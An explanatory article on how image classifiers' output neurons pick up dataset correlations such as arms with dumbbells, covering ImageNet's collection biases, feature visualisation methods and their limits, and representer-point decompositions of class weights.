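# Dataset correlations encoded in the output neurons of image classifiers

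## What an output neuron computes and when a feature counts as spurious

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "koala", "fountain" or "freight car". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. The last layer has one output neuron for each class, which computes a number called the class score. The classifier chooses the class with the highest score. The rules for computing the scores are learned from a large collection of labelled photographs rather than written by hand, so anything in those photographs that helps to predict a label can affect the score. The "koala" score depends on the animal, and quite possibly on the eucalyptus tree around it. Researchers have found that human arms, bird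 feeders, backgrounds and copyright notices affect the scores of image classifiers.

### From pixels to probabilities

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. Successive layers transform them, and the penultimate layer, just before the output neurons, produces a much shorter list. Here x denotes the image and f(x) denotes this list, whose entries are the penultimate features. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them for 1,000 classes. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) divides a classifier at this point into the layers that compute f(x) and a linear classifier, which only multiplies and adds.

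The output neuron of class k has one weight for each penultimate feature (together, the list w_k) and one constant, the bias b_k. Its score is

s_k(x) = w_k · f(x) + b_k

where the dot means: multiply every feature by its weight, then add up the products. A feature with a positive weight counts for the class and one with a negative weight counts against it.

Scores have no natural scale, so a further step called softmax converts them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all classes:

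p_k(x) = exp(s_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x))

In a toy classifier with three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Adding one point to a single class multiplies its odds against any other class by about 2.7, so a few points of misplaced evidence can change the probabilities substantially.

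The weights begin as random numbers. During training, the network computes the class probabilities for a labelled photograph. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label (*Fix your classifier*, 2018). If the correct class got 84 per cent, the error is 0.17; if it got 4 per cent, the error is about 3.2. Back-propagation then calculates how each weight affects the error, and every weight is shifted slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Over many passes through the photographs, this shapes the features and the output neurons together.

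The error depends only on the image and its label. It has no term for where the koala is or what makes an animal a koala. The task therefore never specifies how the network should solve it, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the subject, gives as the first reason networks come to rely on the wrong features. If leaves surround most koalas in the training set but few other animals, a positive weight on leaves lowers the error, so training will tend to produce one.

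### A score with three features

Suppose a network had only three penultimate-layer features, which responded cleanly to grey fur with round ears, to eucalyptus leaves and to bark, respectively. Let the koala neuron have weights of 3, 2 and 0.5 for these features and a bias of −2. The numbers are invented, but a real output neuron does the same arithmetic. Each cell below shows a feature's strength in the picture multiplied by its weight.

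| Picture | Fur and ears | Leaves | Bark | Bias | Koala score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala in a eucalyptus tree | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2.5 × 2 = 5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | −2 | 10 |
| Koala against a bare wall | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Eucalyptus tree, no koala | 0 | 2.5 × 2 = 5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | −2 | 4 |

The koala score is the same for a picture of a koala without a tree as for a picture of an empty tree. The output neuron adds up the evidence, and the sum does not show which part came from the animal. If the other two classes in the toy classifier are "wombat" and "grasshopper", and they score 2 and 1 on the picture of the empty tree, softmax gives "koala" a probability of 84 per cent.

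In ResNet-50 and many similar networks, the output neuron also lacks information about position. Each penultimate feature is an average over all positions in the image, so a leaf feature indicates how much leaf is present but not whether it is in front of the animal or in a far corner.

Real networks are harder to interpret than the table. A real koala score is computed from 2,048 products, and the penultimate features in those products have no labels such as "leaves". A thousand classes share these features, and a single feature may be a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things.

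### ImageNet and the habits of photographers

The weights depend on the training photographs, which in this field usually come from ImageNet. The full database holds about 14 million images in more than 21,000 categories. However, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "trained on ImageNet" typically means trained on a smaller set that served as a competition benchmark from 2012. That set has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, and every image has exactly one label.

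Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers collected images by searching Flickr and other image search engines for the name of each class and its synonyms. The organisers repeated the queries in languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more variety. Paid workers on an online platform then voted on whether each image contained the object. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) note in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the workers only had to confirm that the named object was present, and nobody suggested other labels that might fit as well or better.

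A photograph of a desk could thus enter the dataset as "computer mouse" because someone had searched for a mouse. Kisel and colleagues show one such picture that also contains objects from at least eleven other ImageNet classes, among them a keyboard, a monitor and a printer. Researchers usually test a classifier on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third of these show objects from more than one class. An image's single label usually reflects the search query and often does not name the most prominent object.

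Photographers, like search queries, limit which images a dataset contains. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, use the term "capture bias" for photographers' tendency to photograph a given object in similar ways. People also upload the pictures they consider good, and *OOWL500* (2021) lists some of what this excludes, such as poor light, motion blur and a dog seen from behind. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, examined camera settings across thirteen image collections, including ImageNet, and concluded that most of the pictures were taken in well-lit places, although only about 4 per cent of the ImageNet files still contain the relevant data. Most ImageNet pictures also date from before 2009, so the telephones in them are older models.

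Photographers' habits are easy to see in images of animals. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had ecologists review the wild animal images in the validation set. In five classes of fish (tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar), 61.6 per cent of the images include a person, typically an angler holding the catch out of the water. Many of the jellyfish seem to be in aquariums. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) notes that collecting images from many people in many places averages out individual style, but context can still be strongly biased.

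### Correlated, spurious, harmful

Whether an angler's hands appear in pictures of a tench is a separate question from whether they affect a classifier. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They acknowledge that a spurious feature is difficult to define properly, and they build their definition in three steps.

A feature is *correlated* with a class if it often appears together with the class object but also occurs without it. For example, many photographs show hands with a tench, but most hands hold no tench. The formal version requires only that some images show the feature with the object and others show it without the object. A lamp post would meet this condition for almost any class, so the word "often" is needed to exclude such features. For a classifier, a feature's frequency in a class matters only relative to its frequency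 in other classes, because a feature equally common in all classes predicts none of them.

A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when the classifier uses it as evidence for the class. For example, green pasture may raise a classifier's score for "cow" even though it is not part of the cow. This is not necessarily harmful. People also use context when they judge that a brown shape in a distant field is probably a cow. As long as the classifier does not label an empty meadow "cow", the pasture only supports a decision that still depends on the animal being there.

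A spurious feature is *harmful* when it can trigger the class on its own, without the object. If a classifier labels an image of a graffiti-covered wall "freight car" with no train in it, graffiti is a harmful spurious feature for that class.

Counting photographs is enough to establish a correlation. Showing that a feature is spurious requires some access to the classifier, to test whether its score depends on the feature. Showing that the feature is harmful requires images that contain it but not the object. Ordinary test sets have few of these because they come from the same kind of search as the training images, so a classifier can do well on the standard test and still rely on many harmful features.

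Neuhaus and colleagues describe two forms of harm. In a "spurious class extension", the classifier assigns a class to images that do not belong to it, as with the graffiti. In a "spurious shared feature", the same feature appears with two classes, but more often with one of them. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training images, so a classifier may take the jet as a sign of a fireboat and mislabel a fountain. A single feature can cause both forms of harm.

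Harm is also a matter of degree, though the three-step wording somewhat obscures this. Whether a feature can trigger a class alone depends on how much of it the picture contains and on how the rival classes score. In the toy classifier, the full eucalyptus tree gives the koala neuron a score of 4, which is enough for the classifier to predict "koala". A sparser branch, with leaves at strength 1 and no visible bark, gives it only 2 − 2 = 0, and the classifier predicts "wombat" if that class still scores 2.

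Other papers define "spurious" differently. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found four looser tests. A correlation counts as spurious if it is irrelevant to the task, if it fails on new data, if a human would not use it, or if using it does social or ethical harm. These tests can disagree. Pasture is spurious by the first test because it is irrelevant to the task, but not by the third, because a human would use it. (Neuhaus and colleagues use "harmful" more narrowly than the fourth test, for wrong labels only.) *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* applies "spurious" to the correlation in the data and calls it a "shortcut" once a model relies on it. The survey also separates correlations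 that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, but if a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected.

All these definitions depend on a judgement about what the class is supposed to mean. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird would be spurious. The judgement is easy for most things that appear alongside an object, but harder for the object's parts. A wheel is part of a sports car, for example, but "car wheel" is also a separate ImageNet class.

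### Two questions about one score

Someone who distrusts an image's koala score can ask which part of the image produced it, or which training images shaped the neuron that computed it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems with related mathematics.

Feature attribution is used to answer the question about the image. It assigns each part of one input a number for its contribution to a trained classifier's output, usually drawn as a heatmap over the picture. A simple method, occlusion, covers one patch after another with a grey square and records how much the output changes. For the koala in its tree, an accurate heatmap would divide the twelve positive points among the fur (6), the leaves (5) and the bark (1), but it would not explain why leaves have a weight of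 2.

Tracing an output neuron's weights back to the training images that produced them requires training data attribution, which scores each image by its influence on the trained network. The most direct method is to delete one image, retrain the network and measure what changes. Doing this for every image in ImageNet would take more than a million training runs, so researchers use approximations, many of which estimate the effect from gradients, the quantities used to update the weights during training. Deleting images one at a time also misses their combined effect. If several hundred koala photographs contain eucalyptus, removing any one of them barely changes the weight on leaves, even though together they produced it.

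The two questions therefore need separate evidence. A heatmap that highlights the leaves is evidence that the classifier uses them in this picture, which helps determine whether they are spurious. A list of leafy training photographs helps explain how the classifier came to use leaves. Showing that this causes harm still requires testing the classifier on a picture of a tree without a koala.

A researcher can also start from a plain grey image instead of a photograph and adjust its pixels until a class score rises. This tends to produce meaningless noise with an ordinary classifier, but recognisable things with an adversarially robust model. Such a model has been trained so that small, deliberately misleading changes to its input are less able to alter its answer. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used a robust model to look for spurious features.

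## Dumbbells with arms in images synthesised from an output neuron

An ordinary classifier can also yield recognisable pictures if the search for a high class score rules out noise. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, shows several sets of them. The pictures for "dumbbell", produced from one of Google's own networks, show distorted but recognisable dumbbells, and every picture also includes a muscular arm.

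Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had not fully separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it. They guessed at the cause, writing, "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They did not count the arms in the training photographs, and nobody seems to have published a count since. The guess is also stronger than it needs to be, since arms only have to be more common with dumbbells than with other classes.

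### Following the gradient from a grey image

Researchers call the procedure activation maximisation and its product a feature visualisation. The idea dates from 2009, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were to their knowledge the first to apply it to ImageNet classifiers of the modern kind. They searched for the image x with the highest value of

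s_k(x) − λ‖x‖²

where s_k(x) is the score of class k, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ is a number that sets the strength of this penalty. They measured pixel values from the average training image, so a value of zero meant an average colour. Moving one value from 0 to 1 costs λ, and moving it to 2 costs 4λ, so the penalty favours many small changes over a few extreme ones. The search runs as follows:

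1. Start with an image of zeros, which amounts to a nearly uniform grey.
2. Run it through the network to obtain the class score.
3. Use back-propagation to calculate, for every pixel value, how much the score would change if that value rose slightly. These numbers form the gradient.
4. Shift every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the score minus the penalty, and return to step 2.
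5. After enough rounds, add the average training image back to get a viewable picture.

Training uses the same calculation to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Mordvintsev and colleagues used much the same method but started from random noise instead of grey.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability that softmax derives from it, because the probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. In the toy classifier with scores of 4 for "koala", 2 for "wombat" and 1 for "grasshopper", the koala has a probability of 84 per cent. If the other two scores fall to 0 and −1, the probability rises to about 98 per cent, although the koala's score is still 4. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability, the class was hard to make out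 in the images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from the score, but they were less sure why. Softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

### Keeping the noise out

An unconstrained search usually ends in fine, meaningless patterns that strongly raise the score. If the search runs long enough, some of what the neuron genuinely detects may appear, but the patterns dominate the image. Nobody fully understands why they form. Olah and colleagues trace part of the problem to layers that shrink the image by skipping or merging positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) also point out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that there are so many possible images that some satisfy the objective but are unrecognisable.

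A regulariser is an added rule that steers the search away from such images. The squared penalty above is a mild one, and Olah and colleagues sort the more effective ones into three families.

Frequency penalties discourage rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Total variation, for example, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ and subtracts the result from the objective. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. The edges of real objects are also rapid changes, so both methods weaken them along with the noise.

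Transformation robustness means moving the image slightly before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it raises the score in many different positions. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again.

With a learned prior, the researcher first trains a second model on real photographs, then searches only among images that are plausible under that model. This produces the most lifelike results, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the classifier and which from the second model.

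Olah and colleagues also changed how the image was represented. They replaced pixels with wave patterns, scaled so that coarse and fine ones carried equal energy, and removed the usual correlations between colours. This leaves the peaks of the class score where they were but changes the direction of steepest ascent. The pictures improved considerably, but the researchers could not tell whether the search only became faster or also ended on different peaks.

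How much one can infer from the arm depends on the regulariser. A generator that has learned from photographs of people lifting weights could supply an arm by itself, but a rule about neighbouring pixels could not, because it contains no information about anatomy. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe a general constraint that the image should have statistics like those of natural images, and give correlated neighbouring pixels as an example. If they used only this constraint, the arm came from the classifier. This is slightly uncertain, because *Feature Visualization* records that the 2015 work also explored a more detailed statistical model for class pictures, and the blog post does not specify the settings used for the dumbbells.

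### Eight kinds of grocery store

A class usually contains several different kinds of photograph, and a single synthesised image either mixes them or shows only one. Repeating the search from other random starting images does not help much, because it tends to produce the same image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore chose the starting images deliberately.

For each class, they ran all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs through a network similar to AlexNet, the classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and recorded each photograph's 4,096 activations in the penultimate layer. They compressed these activations to 50 numbers and then to two, which gave each photograph a position on a map with similar photographs close together. A clustering algorithm divided the map into ten groups. For each group, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and used the blurry result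 as the starting image for activation maximisation.

The output neuron for "grocery store" responds to very different things. Nguyen and colleagues show eight kinds of picture for it, including rows of differently coloured produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop seen from the car park. For two of the pictures, the network gave "custard apple" and "fig" higher probabilities than "grocery store". Many training photographs labelled "grocery store" likewise show only rows of apples or artichokes.

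For some output neurons, people appear in only some kinds of synthesised image. The "bow tie" neuron produced images of a tie on a white background, one person wearing a tie, two people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties. The "fishing reel" neuron produced close-ups of reels, reels lying next to fish, and people holding rods beside a lake or the sea. The dumbbell neuron may have a similar range. A plain dumbbell on a white background might also activate it strongly, but the pictures in the blog post would not show this.

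An average of 15 photographs of anglers already contains the outline of an angler, so some of the person in the final picture may be left over from the starting image. Olah and colleagues thought the approach had had limited success. They preferred to synthesise several pictures at once and penalise similarity between them. In one test, the usual single picture for a hidden neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responded to fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this. One that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. But penalising similarity can also introduce irrelevant details, including eyes.

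### VITAL and the problem of a picture that looks right

Older regularisers work poorly on newer networks, where they often produce the same fragment over and over. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations inside the network resemble those of real photographs, instead of one that produces the highest possible activation.

For an output neuron, VITAL runs 50 random training photographs of the class through the network. Each channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions, produces a list of activations. VITAL sorts each list from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists over the photographs. It then adjusts the synthetic image until the image's sorted lists are close to these averages in several layers. Suppose a channel for dog noses has only four positions and the average list is 0, 0, 1, 5, meaning a strong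 response to a nose at one position. An image covered in noses would give 5, 5, 5, 5. Activation maximisation would reward this image, but VITAL penalises it because its list differs from the average. Sorting discards the positions, so the nose can be anywhere in the image.

The pictures are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues tested them with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. CLIP correctly classified 66.6 per cent of the pictures made from a ResNet-50, compared with 69.1 per cent of real photographs. It correctly classified 6.7 per cent of pictures made with the wave-pattern method of Olah and colleagues, and 12.9 per cent of those made with MACO, a 2023 refinement of that method.

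In a study with 58 people, participants rated how well pictures fitted a class name, rated how well pictures of hidden neurons fitted a set of real image patches, and described pictures in their own words without knowing the class. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The supplement to *VITAL* reports a multiple-choice study with 42 people, covering four output neurons and nine hidden ones. For the output neurons, participants answered 100 per cent of questions correctly with VITAL, 92.9 per cent with MACO and 90.5 per cent with the older method. They also reached 100 per cent with DeepInversion, another method that draws on statistics of real images, but their answers were less confident. For the hidden neurons, they answered 95.2 per cent correctly with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with the older method.

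These results show that people can tell what the pictures depict, but not that the output neuron uses everything in them. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that matching activations adds background features such as grass to the picture, because grass activates channels in many animal photographs whether or not it affects the score. They correct this for hidden neurons by weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the neuron, but omit the weighting from their standard pictures of output neurons. When they applied it to "agaric", a kind of mushroom, only the cap and the colour of the spore print remained. They describe the choice as a trade-off between a picture that people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

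The pictures VITAL produces depend on its reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent. The ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal the problem. If the reference photographs for "dumbbell" contained arms, the standard version of VITAL would probably produce arms even if the output neuron did not respond to them. The cruder pictures of 2015 are better evidence of whether the neuron responds to arms.

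### Testing the pictures on people

An alternative to synthesis is to look at the real photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation is more informative, since it can separate what makes a neuron respond from what only tends to appear alongside it. The dumbbell neuron illustrates their point, because its highest-scoring photographs might well contain arms only because many photographs of dumbbells do. In an image synthesised from noise, an arm appears only if the changes that form it raise the objective.

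If this advantage is real, people who see synthesised pictures should be better at predicting what a neuron will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed participants reference images for a channel in Inception V1, a network trained on ImageNet, then asked which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. In the main experiment, ten people achieved 82 per cent with synthesised references and 92 per cent with real photographs. They also gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With a single reference image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for synthesised images and 73 per cent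 for photographs.

A person could succeed at that task by noticing any feature that tends to accompany the right one, so it did not isolate causes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a different square patch covered, and had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knew that the channel responded to a dog's eye and not to its whole face, for example, should choose the copy with the eye visible. The study involved 323 online participants and more than 12,000 trials. Average accuracy was about 68 per cent with synthesised references, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs and other alternatives, and 60 per cent with no references. Synthesised images thus helped a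 little, but they had no clear advantage over the other references in showing what causes a channel to activate, which was supposed to be their strength.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2023 study of nine networks, used similar experiments and found that neither bigger models nor bigger training sets made networks easier to interpret. If anything, the newest networks were harder to interpret than the older ones.

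All these experiments tested hidden channels, whose meaning nobody knows in advance. An output neuron has a class name, and a viewer who knows that the class is "dumbbell" will easily see that an arm is out of place. The results are therefore less relevant to whether viewers notice the arm than to whether they can predict its effect on the score of a new photograph. Viewers might make better predictions with VITAL's pictures. But the 42-person study, which followed the protocol of Zimmermann and colleagues, reports scores only for synthesised pictures, so it does not show whether they are now more useful than photographs.

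### Pictures that take another route through the network

A synthesised image typically activates its target far more than any photograph does. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which examines a model that predicts brain responses, an image optimised for the model's face area activated that area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. A network might process such an extreme input quite differently from a photograph.

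In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) began by adding a small circuit to Inception V1 that included a detector for synthetic images. The circuit passed on the signal of the "feather" neuron for photographs and that of a donut neuron for images under optimisation. The resulting neuron responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation showed a donut. With such circuits on every output neuron, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

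An inspector could notice the extra parts. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2025), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues instead retrained the existing weights. This changed how a neuron responds to the noisy images that the search passes through, but left its response to photographs largely intact. In several networks, they made the images synthesised from output neurons resemble an unrelated target, with a small loss of accuracy. The photographs that activated the neurons most remained much the same, and Bareeva and colleagues recommend looking at them as a check.

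Nobody suggests that anyone tampered with Google's network, but these demonstrations show that a neuron's picture can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. To find out whether this happens in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues synthesised a picture for each output neuron of an unmodified Inception V1. They then compared the activations it produced in every layer with those from real photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the final third.

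An output neuron receives only the penultimate features, so similarity in the late layers matters to some extent, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar activations there can arise in different ways. They conclude from the result that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They tested one visualisation method on one network from 2014. Newer methods may pass the test, although passing would not prove them reliable.

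A perfect feature visualisation shows where a function has its maximum and, if one also minimises the function, where it has its minimum. Someone who knows only the two extreme values can predict their midpoint for every other input and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that for neural networks, including trained ones, no rule for interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because other functions share the same extremes and differ greatly in between. This result concerns the worst case, so the images may still be informative in practice, but any confidence in them has to come from further evidence about the network.

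### What an arm in the picture is evidence for

Three imaginary dumbbell neurons make the problem concrete. The scores are invented.

| How the neuron treats arms | Dumbbell in a hand | Dumbbell on the floor | Arm without a dumbbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and dumbbell each add to the score | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Arm adds to the score only next to a dumbbell | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Dumbbell adds to the score only in a hand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

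All three neurons score highest on a dumbbell in a hand, so activation maximisation could produce the same picture for each. If the best rival class scores 2, the neuron that adds the dumbbell and arm scores would label a bare arm "dumbbell", and the arm would be a harmful spurious feature. The neuron that counts arms only next to a dumbbell would classify all of these images correctly. The one that requires a hand would miss the dumbbell on the floor.

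The picture gives some reason to think that arms raised the dumbbell score of Google's network, at least in images of that kind. If arms had not affected the score, optimising the image to raise it would not have favoured forming one. The picture does not establish how much arms mattered in photographs, whether an arm alone could trigger the class, or how many training photographs contained one. Olah and colleagues, who defend the method, write that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and recommend combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues consider it suitable for exploration but not for confirmation, and advise pairing it with real images. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does so for image generators. A synthesised picture of one internal feature clearly showed a human figure, as did the dataset images that activated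 the feature most.

Tests on photographs have shown that classifiers rely on accompanying body parts to recognise some similar classes. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) added noise to the fingers in 65 photographs of band aids, which lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on them by about 42 percentage points. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) describes a classifier that recognised sunglasses on a face but failed to recognise them when the face was out of view, much like the imaginary neuron that requires a hand.

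The closest thing to such a test for dumbbells comes from Neuhaus and colleagues, who collected web photographs that show a suspected feature without the class object and checked whether ImageNet classifiers still predicted the class. Their collection covers 100 classes with harmful spurious features. Their supplement lists "dumbbell" among these, as one of 46 classes for which an earlier search had reported no spurious feature. Something other than a dumbbell can therefore trigger the class in modern networks, but the list does not establish that it is an arm.

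## An antelope labelled deer, and class weights written as a sum over training images

If arms raise a network's dumbbell score, they must do so through weights the output neuron learned in training. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) showed that, under certain conditions, an output neuron's weights are a sum with one term for each training photograph. The sum explains how context gets into the neuron and lets researchers trace a mistake back to particular photographs. Yeh and colleagues used it to investigate why a network classified antelopes as deer.

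### Setting the gradient to zero

The derivation requires a penalty on large weights in the last layer. Practitioners often add one, usually under the name "weight decay", to keep a network from fitting accidents of its training set. With n training images, training then looks for the lowest value of

(1/n) Σ_i L_i + λ Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

where L_i is the error on image i, ‖w_k‖² is the sum of the squared weights of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

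Suppose training has reached a point at which the gradient of this total is zero. For the weights of class k, the penalty contributes 2λw_k to the gradient. Each image contributes 1/n times its features, f(x_i), multiplied by the rate at which its error changes as the class score rises. For the logarithmic error that classifiers normally use, this rate is p_k(x_i) − t_ik, where t_ik is 1 if the image has label k and 0 if it has another label. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for the weights gives

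w_k = Σ_i α_ik f(x_i), where α_ik = (t_ik − p_k(x_i)) / (2λn)

The difference t_ik − p_k(x_i) is the error that remains for class k on image i after training. For example, if a training image is labelled "koala" and the network gives it probabilities of 84 per cent for "koala", 11 for "wombat" and 4 for "grasshopper", the errors are 0.16, −0.11 and −0.04. The koala weights therefore include a positive multiple of the image's features, and the wombat and grasshopper weights include negative multiples. An image would contribute nothing if the network gave its label a probability of 100 per cent.

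Each image contributes all its features. If the koala sits among leaves, the leaf features enter the koala weights with the same multiplier as the fur features. The leaf features can drop out of the sum only if other images, such as pictures of other animals among leaves, cancel them.

Multiplying both sides by the features of a new image x turns the sum into a breakdown of its class score:

s_k(x) = Σ_i α_ik f(x_i) · f(x)

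Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value, and they call training images with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory. A value is large only if the training image has a large remaining error and its features are similar to those of the new image. In a ResNet-50 the penultimate features are never negative, so the similarity can't be negative either. When the labels serve as the targets, every inhibitory image for a class is therefore labelled as another class.

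The formula is exact only at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Training has to have settled at such a point, but it need not be the best possible solution. The formula also describes only how the last layer combines the finished network's features, not how the training images shaped those features. In a ResNet-50, the last layer holds only about 8 per cent of the weights.

### A strong scene and a faint object

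A class with one object feature and one scene feature is enough to show how context enters the sum. The object feature is +0.3 in every image of the class and −0.3 in every other image, so it identifies the class perfectly but is weak. The scene feature is stronger but less reliable. It is +1 in 90 per cent of class images and 10 per cent of the others, and −1 in the rest. Half the images belong to the class. The target score is +1 for these and −1 for the others. The classifier has no bias term, and training minimises the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights.

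Setting the gradient to zero gives two equations for the object weight a and the scene weight b:

0.19a + 0.24b = 0.3

0.24a + 1.10b = 0.8

The numbers are averages over the training images, with the penalty added where a feature is multiplied by itself. For example, 0.19 is the average square of the object feature (0.09) plus the penalty (0.1), and 0.8 is the average product of the scene feature and the target. The solution is a = 0.91 and b = 0.53.

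With squared error, an image's multiplier is its remaining error (target minus score) divided by 0.1n. The table breaks down the scene weight this way, with rounded figures.

| Training images | Share | Object | Scene | Score | Remaining error | Added to scene weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, usual scene | 45% | +0.3 | +1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.89 |
| Class, other scene | 5% | +0.3 | −1 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −0.63 |
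| Not class, other scene | 45% | −0.3 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.20 | +0.89 |
| Not class, usual scene | 5% | −0.3 | +1 | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.63 |

A typical photograph of the class scores 0.80. The object without its usual scene scores −0.25, so a classifier that accepts positive scores would reject it. The scene alone, with the object feature at zero, scores 0.53, so the classifier would accept it. The scene is therefore a harmful spurious feature.

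Together, the typical images add 1.78 to the scene weight and the exceptions subtract 1.25. Each exception affects the weight more than six times as much as a typical image because its remaining error is much larger, but there are nine typical images for every exception.

Without the penalty, the object weight would be 3.33, the scene weight would be zero, and every score would be exactly right. An object weight of 3.33 incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 3.33², or 1.11, while the penalised solution has a total loss, including errors, of only 0.30. Using the scene adds little penalty because a strong feature needs only a small weight. If the object feature were just as strong, at +1 and −1, the same penalty would give weights of 0.81 for the object and 0.14 for the scene, and the object without its usual scene would get a clearly positive score of 0.67.

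Deleting every exception and solving the equations again raises the scene weight to 0.84, not 1.78, because the remaining errors on the typical images shrink too. The contributions therefore can't be read as predictions of what would happen without the images.

### Which of two predictive features a network prefers

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In the example above, the object is more predictive, but the scene is more available.

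They trained small networks on artificial data with two features, varying how predictive and how available each feature was. The best possible classifier would also make some use of the less reliable feature, so they measured how much more each network relied on it than that classifier would. When the features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When one feature was 64 times as strong as the other, networks over-relied on it even though it indicated the correct label only 85 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the other. The bias grew with the number of layers.

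Hermann and colleagues then encoded the two features as the colours of a circle and a square, placed at random in an image. A ResNet-18 relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when its colour predicted the label less well. They suggest this may be why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

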